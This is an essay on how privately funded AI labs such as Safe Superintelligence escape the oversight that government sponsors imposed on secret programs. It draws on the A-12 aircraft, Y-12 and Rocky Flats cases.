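# Oversight of secret research without a government sponsor, and the privately financed AI lab

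## What is a self-funded AI lab, and what does accountability for secret work require?

Governments and companies both do research in secret. In the United States, federal agencies have ordered, paid for and supervised most of the best-known secret research, on nuclear weapons, military aircraft and codes, even where a contractor's employees did the work in the contractor's building. An agency in this role, called the sponsor, can stop paying, audit the books and decide who may work on the program. Its officials have to explain themselves to Congress, which approves the funding.

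A self-funded lab gets its money from private investors or owners and has no government contract or grant. Most of the famous AI companies sell access to their models, so customers, journalists and outside researchers can at least probe what the companies release. A self-funded lab that sells and releases nothing is harder to hold accountable, because it has neither a sponsor nor users. GeekWire counted a dozen AI labs that had together raised more than $29 billion and, by its reckoning, had not shipped anything a customer could buy. The largest, Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded in 2025, had raised $16.2 billion.

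The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI).

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded SSI (Safe Superintelligence) in June 2024. Sutskever had been chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He joined a failed attempt by its board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and later left the company, a month before SSI was founded. A superintelligence is an AI system more capable than any human, and the founders planned to build a safe one without selling anything first. Asked what "safe" meant, Sutskever compared it to nuclear safety rather than "trust and safety", the term internet companies use for content moderation, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. About 50 people work at SSI, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

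Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised money quickly. In September 2024 its founders announced $1 billion from venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia on the company's *Updates* (2025) page. SSI raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, according to the timeline in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a study by the forecasting service FutureSearch. Calcalist reported that Meta tried to buy SSI that year, failed, and then hired Gross. Sutskever took over as chief executive and told staff and investors that the company would see its work through.

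On 27 July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced an investment in SSI, which it made after what NVIDIA (2026) described as rare access to the lab's closely guarded research. The deal also gives SSI enough of Nvidia's newest chips to raise its computing power about tenfold. Until then, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, but Verdict cited Bloomberg's figure of $5 billion.

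Published totals for SSI's funding differ. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the sum raised at more than $7 billion. FutureSearch added up the three rounds and got about $8 billion, but that total depends on an unconfirmed figure for Nvidia's investment. Most reports still repeat a $32 billion valuation from fifteen months before Nvidia invested. FutureSearch's forecaster also found company-profile sites with funding totals as high as an invented $14.1 billion, and one that listed revenue for SSI, which has nothing to sell. SSI is a private company and need not publish accounts, so outsiders have trouble establishing even how much money it has.

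At the end of July 2026, SiliconANGLE could find no notable model or research paper from SSI. On 26 August, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, expected a first language model by early the following week. The article also described a technical breakthrough, a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Its evidence for this was thin, consisting of estimates by unnamed experts and a social media post by an unnamed Toronto researcher who said he had tried a model from a company he did not identify.

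As of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), which gave a 5% chance of any such release before the end of the year. Even if SSI releases something, it will have worked for more than two years with ample funding and without showing the public any results, and other labs could do the same.

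### Why SSI has no products

Safe Superintelligence's founders have a reasonable safety argument for selling nothing. On its website, the company promises that its business model will keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". A company with a chatbot on the market has to match its competitors' release dates and prices, and it needs the people who could be testing a model's safety to ship the next version. A lab with patient investors can delay a release until its researchers are satisfied.

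Sutskever gave a longer version in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that companies in the market join a rat race that forces difficult trade-offs on them, and that it is better to stay out and emerge only when ready. He also thought the gap in research money between SSI and its rivals was smaller than it seemed. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its rivals, but they spend much of their money on inference (running finished models for customers), sales staff and product features. Patel countered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that the bigger companies split their research across many more projects.

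The argument from insulation has two difficulties. The first is that a lab without customers still has investors. Globes reported that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, though it gave no source beyond "it is estimated". Sutskever offered Patel no revenue plan and said the answer would reveal itself in time.

Patel raised the other difficulty, which concerns how engineers make things safe. Airliners crash less often than they did decades ago, and serious bugs in Linux are harder to find, largely because people used these things, noticed the failures and fixed them. Patel asked why superintelligence would be different. Sutskever conceded much of this. He said that even a lab heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, and that over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI early and in steps. He answered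 "Maybe" when asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence.

He told Patel that he changed his mind because people cannot imagine very powerful AI from a description. They have to see it, and once they do, governments and the public will want to do something about it. He said this change of mind might affect SSI's plans, and that the benefit of having AI out in public was a reason to head a little less directly for superintelligence. If seeing the technology moves outsiders to act, a lab that shows nothing delays their reaction. A lab insulated from customers is also insulated from the people who tend to come with them, such as security researchers looking for flaws, reporters, and lawyers for people who have been harmed.

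### Commercial secrecy and classified information

SSI's silence is commercial secrecy. A company declines to publish, and trade secret law protects its valuable information as long as it takes reasonable steps to keep that information confidential. For example, Sutskever said in the Patel interview that he had opinions about a certain principle of machine learning, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. Nothing suggests that those circumstances included a government order.

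Classified information, by contrast, is information whose disclosure the government restricts, by statute or executive order, for national security reasons. An official can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. (Nuclear information is the main exception.) A private lab's discoveries about AI therefore don't become classified merely because they are important or dangerous.

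Oversight depends on who decides on access. The owner of a commercial secret may show it to anyone, so SSI could let Nvidia in without asking an official. The owner may also refuse anyone who has no legal power to demand access. The managers of a contractor with classified information may not show the work to a prospective investor or hide it from the sponsor, whose security inspectors visit as a condition of the contractor holding the information.

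So classification comes with a group of outsiders whose job is to examine the secret work, and commercial secrecy does not. An official with the power to demand a company's records can usually get them even if they contain trade secrets, but an official must first have that power and know enough to use it.

### Four parts of accountability

Publication can't be the test of accountability for secret work, or every weapons laboratory would fail it by design. A more useful standard asks about particular people outside the organisation. Secret work is accountable to the extent that:

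1. someone outside learns what the organisation is doing;
2. they can check it, without having to take the organisation's word;
3. they can order a change, up to and including a stop;
4. they answer to the public for how they use these powers.

The four requirements are, in short, knowledge, verification, authority and public answerability. The standard requires someone who learns the secret to answer to the public, but the public doesn't have to learn it.

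People and institutions can easily have some of these without the rest. Readers of the August reports about SSI had a little knowledge but no verification. An investor who studies a lab's research before putting money in may have knowledge and some verification, but answers to the fund's partners or the company's shareholders. Members of Congress answer to voters and can pass laws, but may not know what a particular lab is doing. A newspaper can inform the public but has no power to order a lab to do anything.

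How much authority a funder has over a laboratory depends on how much the laboratory needs its money. If a laboratory relies on one agency's payments, that agency's threat to stop paying is close to a command. The same threat from one investor among a dozen is weaker, because the lab can look for the money elsewhere. A lab that already has several billion dollars can ignore such threats for some time.

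An AI lab that releases nothing can still have something to account for because of internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases it. Most unpublished research in private companies harms nobody, and no one proposes to put an official in every building. But Patel raised with Sutskever the worry that a sufficiently good learning algorithm might become better than its makers at machine learning research and go on to improve itself. This could happen without a product launch. Sutskever himself summarised the problem with advanced AI as "the whole problem is the power", and a model has that power before it goes on sale.

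None of this shows that SSI has built anything dangerous. It is a small lab that has had less computing power than the largest companies, and it may have some promising experiments and little else. FutureSearch guessed that SSI would reach the level of the leading models around April 2031, and thought the most likely outcome through 2028, at 42%, was that the public would see nothing. Those are one forecaster's numbers, and its estimate for a 2026 release had dropped from 38% to 8% after the August rumour came to nothing. The concern is that outsiders can't do much better than this. A regulator with knowledge and verification could find out whether the lab had a powerful model without relying on forecasts.

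### The claim under test

The thesis is that, for secret programs in the United States, a paying government customer supplied most of the four parts of accountability. The sponsor's officials knew what the work was because they had commissioned it. They could check it because the contract let their auditors and inspectors in. They could order changes because they could stop paying, and they answered to the voters through Congress. If this is right, a self-funded lab escapes most of the traditional oversight by getting its money elsewhere, without having to evade a rule or lie to an inspector.

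A weaker claim, easily mistaken for this one, is that the customer was one of several channels of oversight. The others might include laws that govern a dangerous material or activity regardless of who pays for it, regulators with their own powers of inspection, the courts, and employees who report wrongdoing. On this view, SSI's lack of a sponsor closes one channel and leaves the rest open, at least in principle.

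Most of the history fits both claims, because most secret programs had a government sponsor throughout, and nobody found out what would have happened without one. If the weaker claim is true, officials may be able to use existing powers to oversee a lab like SSI. But if the thesis is true, those powers will mostly turn out to be contract terms or conditions on public money, and Congress would have to create replacements. The informative cases are therefore those in which payment and control were separate: secret work that the government tried to control without having paid for it, paid programs in which the effective check came from somewhere other than the sponsor, and safety rules that bind only those who take public money.

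One complication is that the sponsor was both a customer and a government. A private company that buys research can refuse to pay for bad work, but it cannot prosecute a scientist who leaks the results. A federal agency can also refuse to pay, and its government can prosecute the leaker. For each power, then, the question is whether the government would still have had it if somebody else had been paying. It clearly could not have refused payment, but it might well have been able to prosecute someone for leaking nuclear secrets.

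Some of the most important powers rest on government rules but depend in practice on a company wanting to sell to the government. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may hold classified information, and it comes with security inspections under government rules. A company normally seeks the clearance, and accepts the inspections, because it wants classified contracts. A lab that wants no such contract has no reason to apply.

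## How did a government customer oversee secret work by contractors?

Oversight of a company doing secret work for the US government follows a fairly fixed order. Security officials clear the company, and the contract sets out what it must protect. Program managers and auditors then monitor the work until it ends or the agency stops it. Inspectors general, Congress's auditors and a few congressional committees oversee the agency.

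Most of these arrangements already existed in January 1991, when the Navy cancelled the A-12, a secret attack aircraft. It had paid out $2.68 billion, and no A-12 had flown. The Navy's leaders learned of the program's problems late, even though the Navy had nearly every power a customer can have over a contractor.

### The clearance and the security specification

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the industrial security rules in 32 CFR Part 117, requires a contracting agency or a contractor that already has a clearance to put the company forward. The company must also need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one. An agency can put a company forward while the company is still bidding, before any contract is signed.

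Officials then look at who owns and runs the company. Too much foreign ownership or control disqualifies it. Its senior manager, its security officer and the person in charge of its insider threat program all need personal clearances.

Once cleared, a company has to let inspectors in. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* for cleared contractors lets the department responsible for the company's security, usually the Department of Defense, decide how often to inspect and do so unannounced. Inspectors may examine every area and container the company controls. The company must also arrange private interviews with its employees when investigators ask, and inspect itself at least once a year, with a written certification from its senior manager. Because a contractor agrees to all this in advance, inspectors avoid most disputes over search warrants.

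The inspectors' job is only to check whether the company is protecting classified information, not whether its research is safe, sensible, within budget or likely to work.

If a company can't or won't follow the security rules, officials can revoke its clearance or take the milder step of invalidating it, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets it finish existing ones if the contracting agency agrees. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor may also ask the government to end its clearance, and would then have to return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Ending its clearance would deprive a defence company of a large part of its income.

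The clearance makes a company eligible to handle secrets, and the contract specifies which ones. Any contract that requires access to classified information must include a standard security clause and a security specification, for which defence agencies use DD Form 254. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security classification requirements and guidance*, the specification covers the level of classification, where the company may store the material, what it may disclose and which officials interpret the rules. The agency revises the specification as the work changes and, when the contract ends, decides what the company may keep.

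Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* rules, only a government official with written authority, not a contractor, can make an original classification decision, and guidance on applying it comes only from the contracting agency. In principle, this stops a company from classifying a result because it is embarrassing.

The purchasing rules behind the form have moved to a rewritten Part 40 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government buying. Defence contracting officers have used the new part since 1 February 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation*. The trigger in 32 CFR 2004.30 is still a contract that requires access to classified information.

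### Reviews, payments and audits

Once work starts, the agency learns about it mainly from design reviews and the contractor's bills. At a design review, the contractor's engineers present their work and the agency decides whether to accept it. On a long development contract, the agency usually makes progress payments, which cover part of the contractor's costs before it has delivered anything. For the A-12, the contractors billed monthly for 80% of their allowable costs.

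Progress payments give the agency a way to limit its losses. If the contractor's likely total cost rises above the contract price, the contracting officer has to apply a loss ratio, roughly the price divided by the estimated total cost. On a $4 billion contract that will cost $5 billion to complete, the ratio is 80%, so the agency counts only 80% of the contractor's costs when it works out the next payment. If the contractor reports too low an estimate of total cost, the agency overpays, at least for a while.

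Pentagon officials therefore require large contractors with risky contracts to track their work with a method called earned value management. It compares the work a contractor planned to do by a given date with the work done and its cost. The policy has hardly changed since 1967, according to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026). Wayne Abba, who was the Pentagon's senior analyst for contract performance at the time of the A-12, warns that the method cannot prevent an overrun by itself, because managers have to act on the numbers.

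Auditors check the records behind the bills. Their right of access comes from federal statute (10 U.S.C. 3841 for defence contracts) and from an audit clause in the contract. This right mostly covers contracts whose price depends on the contractor's costs or on cost data the contractor supplied. A company that sells the government an ordinary commercial product at a fixed price normally doesn't have to give auditors this access. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) does much of the auditing and keeps resident auditors at large contractors' plants.

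Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, during the Civil War, to deal with fraud by military suppliers. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. For example, a contractor could be liable if it knowingly understated its cost estimate to draw larger progress payments. The Act would not cover a lab that misled people about the dangers of its research without asking for or owing any federal money.

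If the work goes badly enough, the agency can terminate the contract, either for default or for convenience. It can terminate for default when the contractor has failed to perform, and can then demand back progress payments for work it never accepted. Termination for convenience requires no fault by the contractor but costs the agency more, because the agency ordinarily owes the contractor its costs so far, the expense of shutting down and a reasonable profit on the work performed, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). Neither kind of termination forbids the company to continue similar research at its own expense, although it would have to do so without the government's classified material.

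### The overseers above the agency

An agency may overlook problems in a secret program it pays for because it wants the program to succeed, so other officials check the agency.

Each large department has an inspector general, an official who audits and investigates it from the inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets inspectors general subpoena documents, including from contractors. The Secretary of Defense can block an investigation on national security grounds, but has to give Congress the reasons.

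The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until 2004, works for Congress. It can examine the records of federal agencies and many of their contractors. To review a secret program, its auditors need the right clearances, and someone in Congress has to know enough about the program to ask them a useful question.

Congress also has to vote the money. Special access programs are classified programs with tighter limits on access than ordinary classification, and they have their own reporting law, 10 U.S.C. 119. By 1 March each year the Secretary of Defense must send the total budget request for these programs to the defence committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and Senate, with their defence subcommittees. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section also requires a short description of each program in the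 budget, its main milestones and its actual cost in every earlier year. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119*, the Pentagon can't start a new special access program until 30 days after it notifies these committees.

If including certain information in the report would harm national security, the Secretary can waive that part of the requirement and instead give the information, with a justification, to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defence committee. The U.S. Code requires a separate decision for each case. Programs handled this way are called "waived" programs. The four full committees have eight such members between them, so a very small group stands in for Congress on the most sensitive programs. Those members can still try to cut a program's funding, but they can't explain why to most of their colleagues.

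Similar laws cover special access programs at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and elsewhere in the government. All of them require a federal body to report. They impose no duty on private companies, and no official has to report a project that isn't in a federal budget.

Employees of cleared contractors have a few ways to report a problem without leaking secrets. Federal agencies run hotlines for security violations, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to tell their staff about them. A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report gross waste, gross mismanagement or lawbreaking on a defence contract, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. Employees can take such reports to an inspector general, the GAO or a member of Congress, among others. Another law,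 50 U.S.C. 3234, covers contractors for the intelligence agencies. A cleared employee still has to find someone with the right clearance to report to, which can be difficult in a special access program.

### How the Navy lost control of the A-12

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives the terms. The target price was $4.379 billion and the ceiling was $4.777 billion. The Navy and the companies would share costs between the target and the ceiling, and the companies would pay any costs above the ceiling. The companies had to deliver eight aircraft for flight tests and five test articles for use on the ground, and the first flight was due in June 1990. The A-12 was a special access program from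 the beginning.

The ceiling price seemed to protect the Navy well, but it also gave the companies a strong reason to avoid admitting how much the aircraft would cost, because they had to absorb any costs above it.

#### The warnings

By July 1989, a cost analyst at the Naval Air Systems Command had noted in a footnote to her monthly summary that one projection put the cost some $200 million above the ceiling. In October the Pentagon comptroller's staff drafted a budget paper that forecast a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay. They withdrew it after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it. In December the Navy accepted a major design review even though the contractors had not finished the work for it, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992).

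That same month Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. Abba's office normally analysed the cost reports on large contracts for senior officials, but secrecy had kept it from seeing those for the A-12. It got access on 26 March 1990, and one of Abba's colleagues read the data that day and reported that the contract was a disaster. The head of the office, Gary Christle, compared the contractors' monthly reports with records from earlier aircraft, and within a day or two concluded that the A-12 would go at least $1 billion over its ceiling.

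Christle used the reports that the contractors had been sending to the Navy every month, and he told the Inspector General's investigators that the problems were easy to see in them.

Betti heard the estimate on 4 April and doubted it. He thought Christle was knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. On 13 April he telephoned the contractors. General Dynamics told him any overrun would be between $100 million and $300 million, which the companies could absorb, while McDonnell Douglas expected none. On 26 April Cheney told Congress that development would finish within the ceiling and that the aircraft would fly by early 1991.

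On 31 May the Navy took up its option to buy the first six production aircraft, for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they couldn't absorb the cost overrun and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

#### The Beach inquiry

In July 1990 the Secretary of the Navy asked Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, to find out how this had happened. Beach's team questioned contractors, auditors and officials under oath, and he reported in November. He concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problem if people had used them properly. The contractors' cost systems worked, and analysts had read the trends correctly, but managers hadn't relied on the analysts' reports.

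DCAA's resident auditors at both plants had skipped checks listed as essential in their manual. The contracting officers there had not compared the bills with the physical progress of the aircraft or applied a loss ratio when the evidence warranted one. After Beach's team started asking questions, DCAA audited the payments again and found that the Navy had overpaid by $227 million because both companies had used cost estimates that were too low. McDonnell Douglas had prepared two higher estimates in April and May 1990 but used neither in its payment requests. DCAA referred the matter to criminal investigators.

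In September the contracting officers began applying a loss ratio, initially 90.4%. The Navy reported that it had recovered the $227 million by reducing or withholding later payments. But the Inspector General thought the estimate behind the ratio was much too low, because it assumed that the Navy would accept an aircraft heavier than the contract allowed. By then the companies were getting only about 71 cents' worth of planned work for each dollar they spent. In December the Navy's estimate for completing the development contract was $7.5 billion, and the Pentagon's independent cost group put the full development cost, including the government's own expenses, at $10.6 billion.

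Several people had kept bad news to themselves. Beach found that the contractors should have reported the likely overrun during Cheney's review, and that the Navy's program manager had been too optimistic in his briefings. Abba adds that one admiral suppressed the cost figures so that they wouldn't distract a senior official from approving the next stage. The Navy censured and reassigned two officers and asked another to retire early.

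Investigators disagreed about Betti. Beach's team judged his actions appropriate, but three of its members, including Christle, came from Betti's own organisation. The more independent Inspector General found that Betti had accepted general assurances without enough scepticism, and Betti resigned in December. Abba, who admired Betti and worked for Christle, thought this was unfair because Betti had done more than his predecessors to make the Pentagon take costs seriously.

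#### Did secrecy cause the failure?

Secrecy made the oversight worse. It kept Abba's office out until March 1990, and when Christle arrived, officials could dismiss him as a newcomer. In January 1990 members of the independent cost group visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth, where security rules required them to hand over their notes to the contractor for review. One set disappeared, and the company then concluded that it had contained no classified information. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned any procedure that gave a contractor control over the notes of the people overseeing it, and recommended that Cheney examine oversight of special access programs generally.

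But secrecy is only part of the explanation. The Navy's program office had full access and had seen worrying figures since the summer of 1989. The comptroller's staff had also obtained enough data to forecast a large overrun. The tight limits on access did the most harm by leaving the program largely to people who wanted it to continue, with few outsiders able to contradict them.

One disclosure came from outside the secret system. General Dynamics sold shares to the public, so it had to file quarterly reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Its report for the quarter ending in June 1990 recorded a $450 million loss on the A-12. McDonnell Douglas recorded no loss, although the two companies had agreed to split profits and losses evenly. In October, Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, asked the Inspector General to explain the difference. The Inspector General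 concluded that McDonnell Douglas should have reported a potential loss too. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, began its own informal inquiry. The companies had already told the Navy about the overrun, but the filings gave Congress a specific discrepancy to ask about in a program whose details were secret.

#### Cancellation

On 17 December 1990 the Navy gave the contractors until 2 January to fix the problems. The contractors denied that they were in default and asked for $1.4 billion more. The Inspector General's team recommended termination, Cheney refused to ask Congress for money to bail the companies out, and on 7 January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default. Congress had appropriated just over $6.7 billion for the program, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991), so ending the contract then saved the government a good deal of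 money.

The contractors had spent $3.88 billion on development. The Navy had paid them $2.68 billion, which GAO's *Naval Aviation* divides into $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews and $1.35 billion in progress payments. The Navy demanded the $1.35 billion back because it had never accepted the work. In February the Pentagon agreed to defer repayment until the courts ruled, partly to avoid extreme financial pressure on the companies and to preserve the defence industry. Although the contractors depended on the Pentagon's money, the Pentagon also needed them, which limited how much pressure it could apply.

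### Twenty-three years in court

The contractors sued in 1991. One of their main arguments was that the government had learned how to build stealth aircraft from the Air Force's B-2 and F-117A and had failed to share that knowledge. Under earlier court decisions, failure to share such "superior knowledge" could excuse a contractor's default.

To test the argument, the lawyers needed details of other secret programs. The government gave ten members of the contractors' legal team access to information on the B-2 and F-117A, and four could see even the most sensitive parts. In March 1993 a former Navy official revealed military secrets in a deposition, and copies circulated widely for a month before security officials noticed. Another deposition that July revealed more. The Air Force then warned that even simple questions could expose secrets. It relied on the state-secrets privilege, which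 lets the government withhold evidence from a court to protect national security.

The trial court stopped the search for evidence on superior knowledge because its judge thought any ruling on it would be "a sham" with so many important facts hidden. This was obviously unfair, because the government was demanding $1.35 billion for the contractors' default while its secrecy stopped them from proving their excuse.

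In 1996 the trial court converted the termination into one for convenience and awarded the companies $1.2 billion, but an appeals court reversed that decision. The trial court upheld the default termination in 2001, was overturned on appeal again, and upheld it once more in 2007. At one point about 60 lawyers were working on the case full-time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit filed in ’91 over aircraft settled* (2014).

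The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on the case in May 2011. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that if state secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defence, the court can't enforce the government's claim and must leave both sides with the money and property they had when the suit began. The contractors kept the $1.35 billion for the time being, and the government kept the $1.2 billion the contractors wanted. The ruling also spared the companies a possible bill of $3 billion including interest, according to AJOT's *Boeing, General Dynamics reach $400 mln A-12 settlement with Navy*.

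Contractors might now be tempted to raise weak defences in the hope that secrecy would end the case. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this unlikely, partly because courts can punish bad conduct and partly because defence contractors are "repeat players" who won't want to lose their next multibillion-dollar contract. The Court was thus relying partly on the government's future business to keep contractors honest in cases judges could no longer decide.

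The parties settled in January 2014. General Dynamics and Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, each agreed to provide about $200 million in goods or services, according to the Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*. The government paid nothing on the contractors' claims. Boeing's share included three EA-18G electronic warfare aircraft, and General Dynamics gave the Navy a credit on a destroyer it was already building, so the settlement depended on the companies still doing business with the Navy.

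### Contract, clearance or statute

Several of the powers used on the A-12 came from Acts of Congress, but most of those Acts apply only to federal programs, contracts or payments. Inspectors general and the GAO examine the government's activities and finances, and the reporting law for special access programs binds the Secretary of Defense. The False Claims Act is broader and covers anyone, with or without a contract, who makes a false claim for federal money or improperly avoids paying money owed to the government.

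The securities rules were the only ones that applied to the A-12's builders regardless of their dealings with the government. They applied because the companies had public shareholders, and Safe Superintelligence has none.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance and security inspections | A government need for the company to have classified information | Clearance |
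| Security specification (DD Form 254) | A contract that requires classified access | Contract |
| Design reviews and progress payments | The terms of the contract | Contract |
| Access to cost records and defence audits | A contract of a type that the audit rules cover | Contract, backed by statute |
| False Claims Act | A false claim for federal money, or avoiding a debt to the government | Statute, with no contract needed |
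| Termination | The contractor's default or the agency's convenience | Contract |
| Inspectors general and the GAO | A federal program or federal spending | Statute, but tied to the government's involvement |
| Appropriations and special access reports | A program in the federal budget | Constitution and statute, but binding the government |
| Security hotlines for contractor staff | Work at a cleared company | Clearance |
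| Protection from reprisals for contractor staff | Employment by a government contractor | Statute, but tied to the contract |
| Quarterly reports to investors | Publicly traded shares | Statute that applies regardless of government work |

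## How much of the oversight of secret programs really came from the sponsor?

The Navy had enough power to control the A-12 and largely failed to use it. The thesis faces a harder test when the sponsor itself breaks the law, hides a program from people who might object, or raises money where Congress can't see it. Somebody else then has to step in, and their right to do so can't come from the sponsor.

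Courts, investigators and journalists documented five cases of this kind from the 1980s and 1990s. All five became public because something had gone wrong, so they give little idea of how often a sponsor's officials quietly fixed a problem.

### Waste law at the Y-12 weapons plant

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made parts for nuclear weapons. It belonged to the Department of Energy, which paid for the work, supervised it and claimed the sole right to regulate its waste. In early 1983 a federal employee complained about pollution there. That May the department admitted that the plant had lost about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977.

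Two nonprofit groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the department, and the State of Tennessee joined them. They needed no clearance or contract to sue, because the Clean Water Act and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the federal law on hazardous waste, both let private citizens sue violators. RCRA also applies to federal facilities on the same terms as to anyone else.

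The department argued that RCRA doesn't apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. It said RCRA would let states regulate a federal nuclear plant and let outside agencies set safety standards that the Act left to the department. It also said that RCRA makes inspection records public, which might expose Restricted Data, the nuclear information that the Act makes secret no matter who produces it. While the lawsuit was pending, the Department of Justice wrote in an opinion that it thought the department could show that particular parts of RCRA didn't apply, for instance where they conflicted with the rules on Restricted Data.

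Judge Robert Taylor rejected all three arguments in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984). Y-12 was already subject to state rules under other environmental laws. The Atomic Energy Act let the department set safety standards but didn't stop others from doing so. The department had asserted that RCRA would force it to reveal Restricted Data but had not shown how. Taylor wrote that he could no more assume this than assume that RCRA would make a private business disclose its trade secrets. If there was a real conflict, the President could exempt the plant, and the department had apparently never asked him to.

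Taylor found that the department had broken both laws. Its 1974 water permit covered discharges at four places, but more than 200 other pipes emptied into a single creek. He ordered the department to apply for the missing permits but imposed no fine or injunction, because the plant was essential to the country's nuclear defence and the department had started to reduce the harm.

A 1987 federal rule extended the result to the department's other sites. According to *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #38*, the rule put their non-radioactive hazardous chemicals under the control of the states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Radioactive material stayed under the Atomic Energy Act, with the department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in charge.

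The environmental groups therefore won outside supervision of Y-12's mercury and chromium, which many factories produce, but the sponsor kept control of the plant's nuclear material, the most unusual danger there. A general law covers the harms its drafters had in mind, which may not include the most worrying thing about a secret laboratory.

### The raid on Rocky Flats

Rockwell International ran the Rocky Flats plant near Denver for the Department of Energy from 1975. About 6,000 people worked there making the plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons. The department had weak financial control over its contractors. *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), a history of the site, records that the contractors earned a profit based on subjective performance ratings and bore little financial risk.

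Workers at the plant mixed waste with concrete to make blocks called pondcrete, and left them in a parking lot for three years. The blocks crumbled, and rain and melting snow washed some of the material into the soil. When members of the public asked about hazards at the plant, officials often refused to answer, saying the records were classified, according to EBSCO.

The first evidence of crimes came from files at the Colorado Department of Health, a state agency that was supposed to enforce environmental law at the Rocky Flats plant. The FBI and the EPA investigated for two years. In December 1988 the FBI flew over the plant and found an unpermitted incinerator running after hours, according to Law Week Colorado's *Rocky Flats Becomes National Environmental Crisis*. The investigators then wrote a 116-page affidavit alleging that Rockwell and the Department of Energy had knowingly hidden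 the state of the plant from the public, according to *A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado*.

The affidavit supported a search warrant, which a judge may issue when there is probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. A warrant is as effective against a private company as against a government plant. According to Young's *Fifty for 150* (2026), when FBI agent Jon Lipsky arrived at Rocky Flats on 6 June 1989, the staff thought he was there for a briefing on ecoterrorism. Dozens of investigators were waiting to follow him in.

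Agents also searched the Department of Energy office in Albuquerque that oversaw the plant. A spokesman for the office said the agents wouldn't specify the allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). So the investigators were treating the sponsor as a possible suspect.

The department suspended nuclear operations at Rocky Flats after the raid, replaced Rockwell with another contractor, EG&G, and never resumed making weapons parts there. The sudden shutdown made the site somewhat less safe because, as Buffer notes, it left large quantities of plutonium in the buildings.

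In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to crimes under the hazardous waste and water laws. It paid an $18.5 million fine, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. The special grand jury had heard evidence for almost two years and wanted indictments, but the Justice Department settled with the company instead, the author Kristen Iversen told Yellow Scene (2013). A House subcommittee held hearings on the case that autumn, most of them closed to the public.

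The jurors' own report, the *Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2* (1992), accused the Department of Energy of keeping independent inspectors out of the plant, and the department's regional managers of ignoring evidence of environmental problems. It also concluded that Rockwell controlled the department by controlling what it learned about conditions at the plant. Jurors hear the prosecution's evidence without a full reply from the defence, so these are accusations. If the jurors are right about the flow of information, the sponsor's access was much less useful than it looked on paper.

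The jurors criticized the outside regulators almost as harshly. They found that the state health department had known about violations before the raid and that the EPA had ignored problems at the plant. Both agencies had legal authority over Rocky Flats but made little use of it until the FBI became involved.

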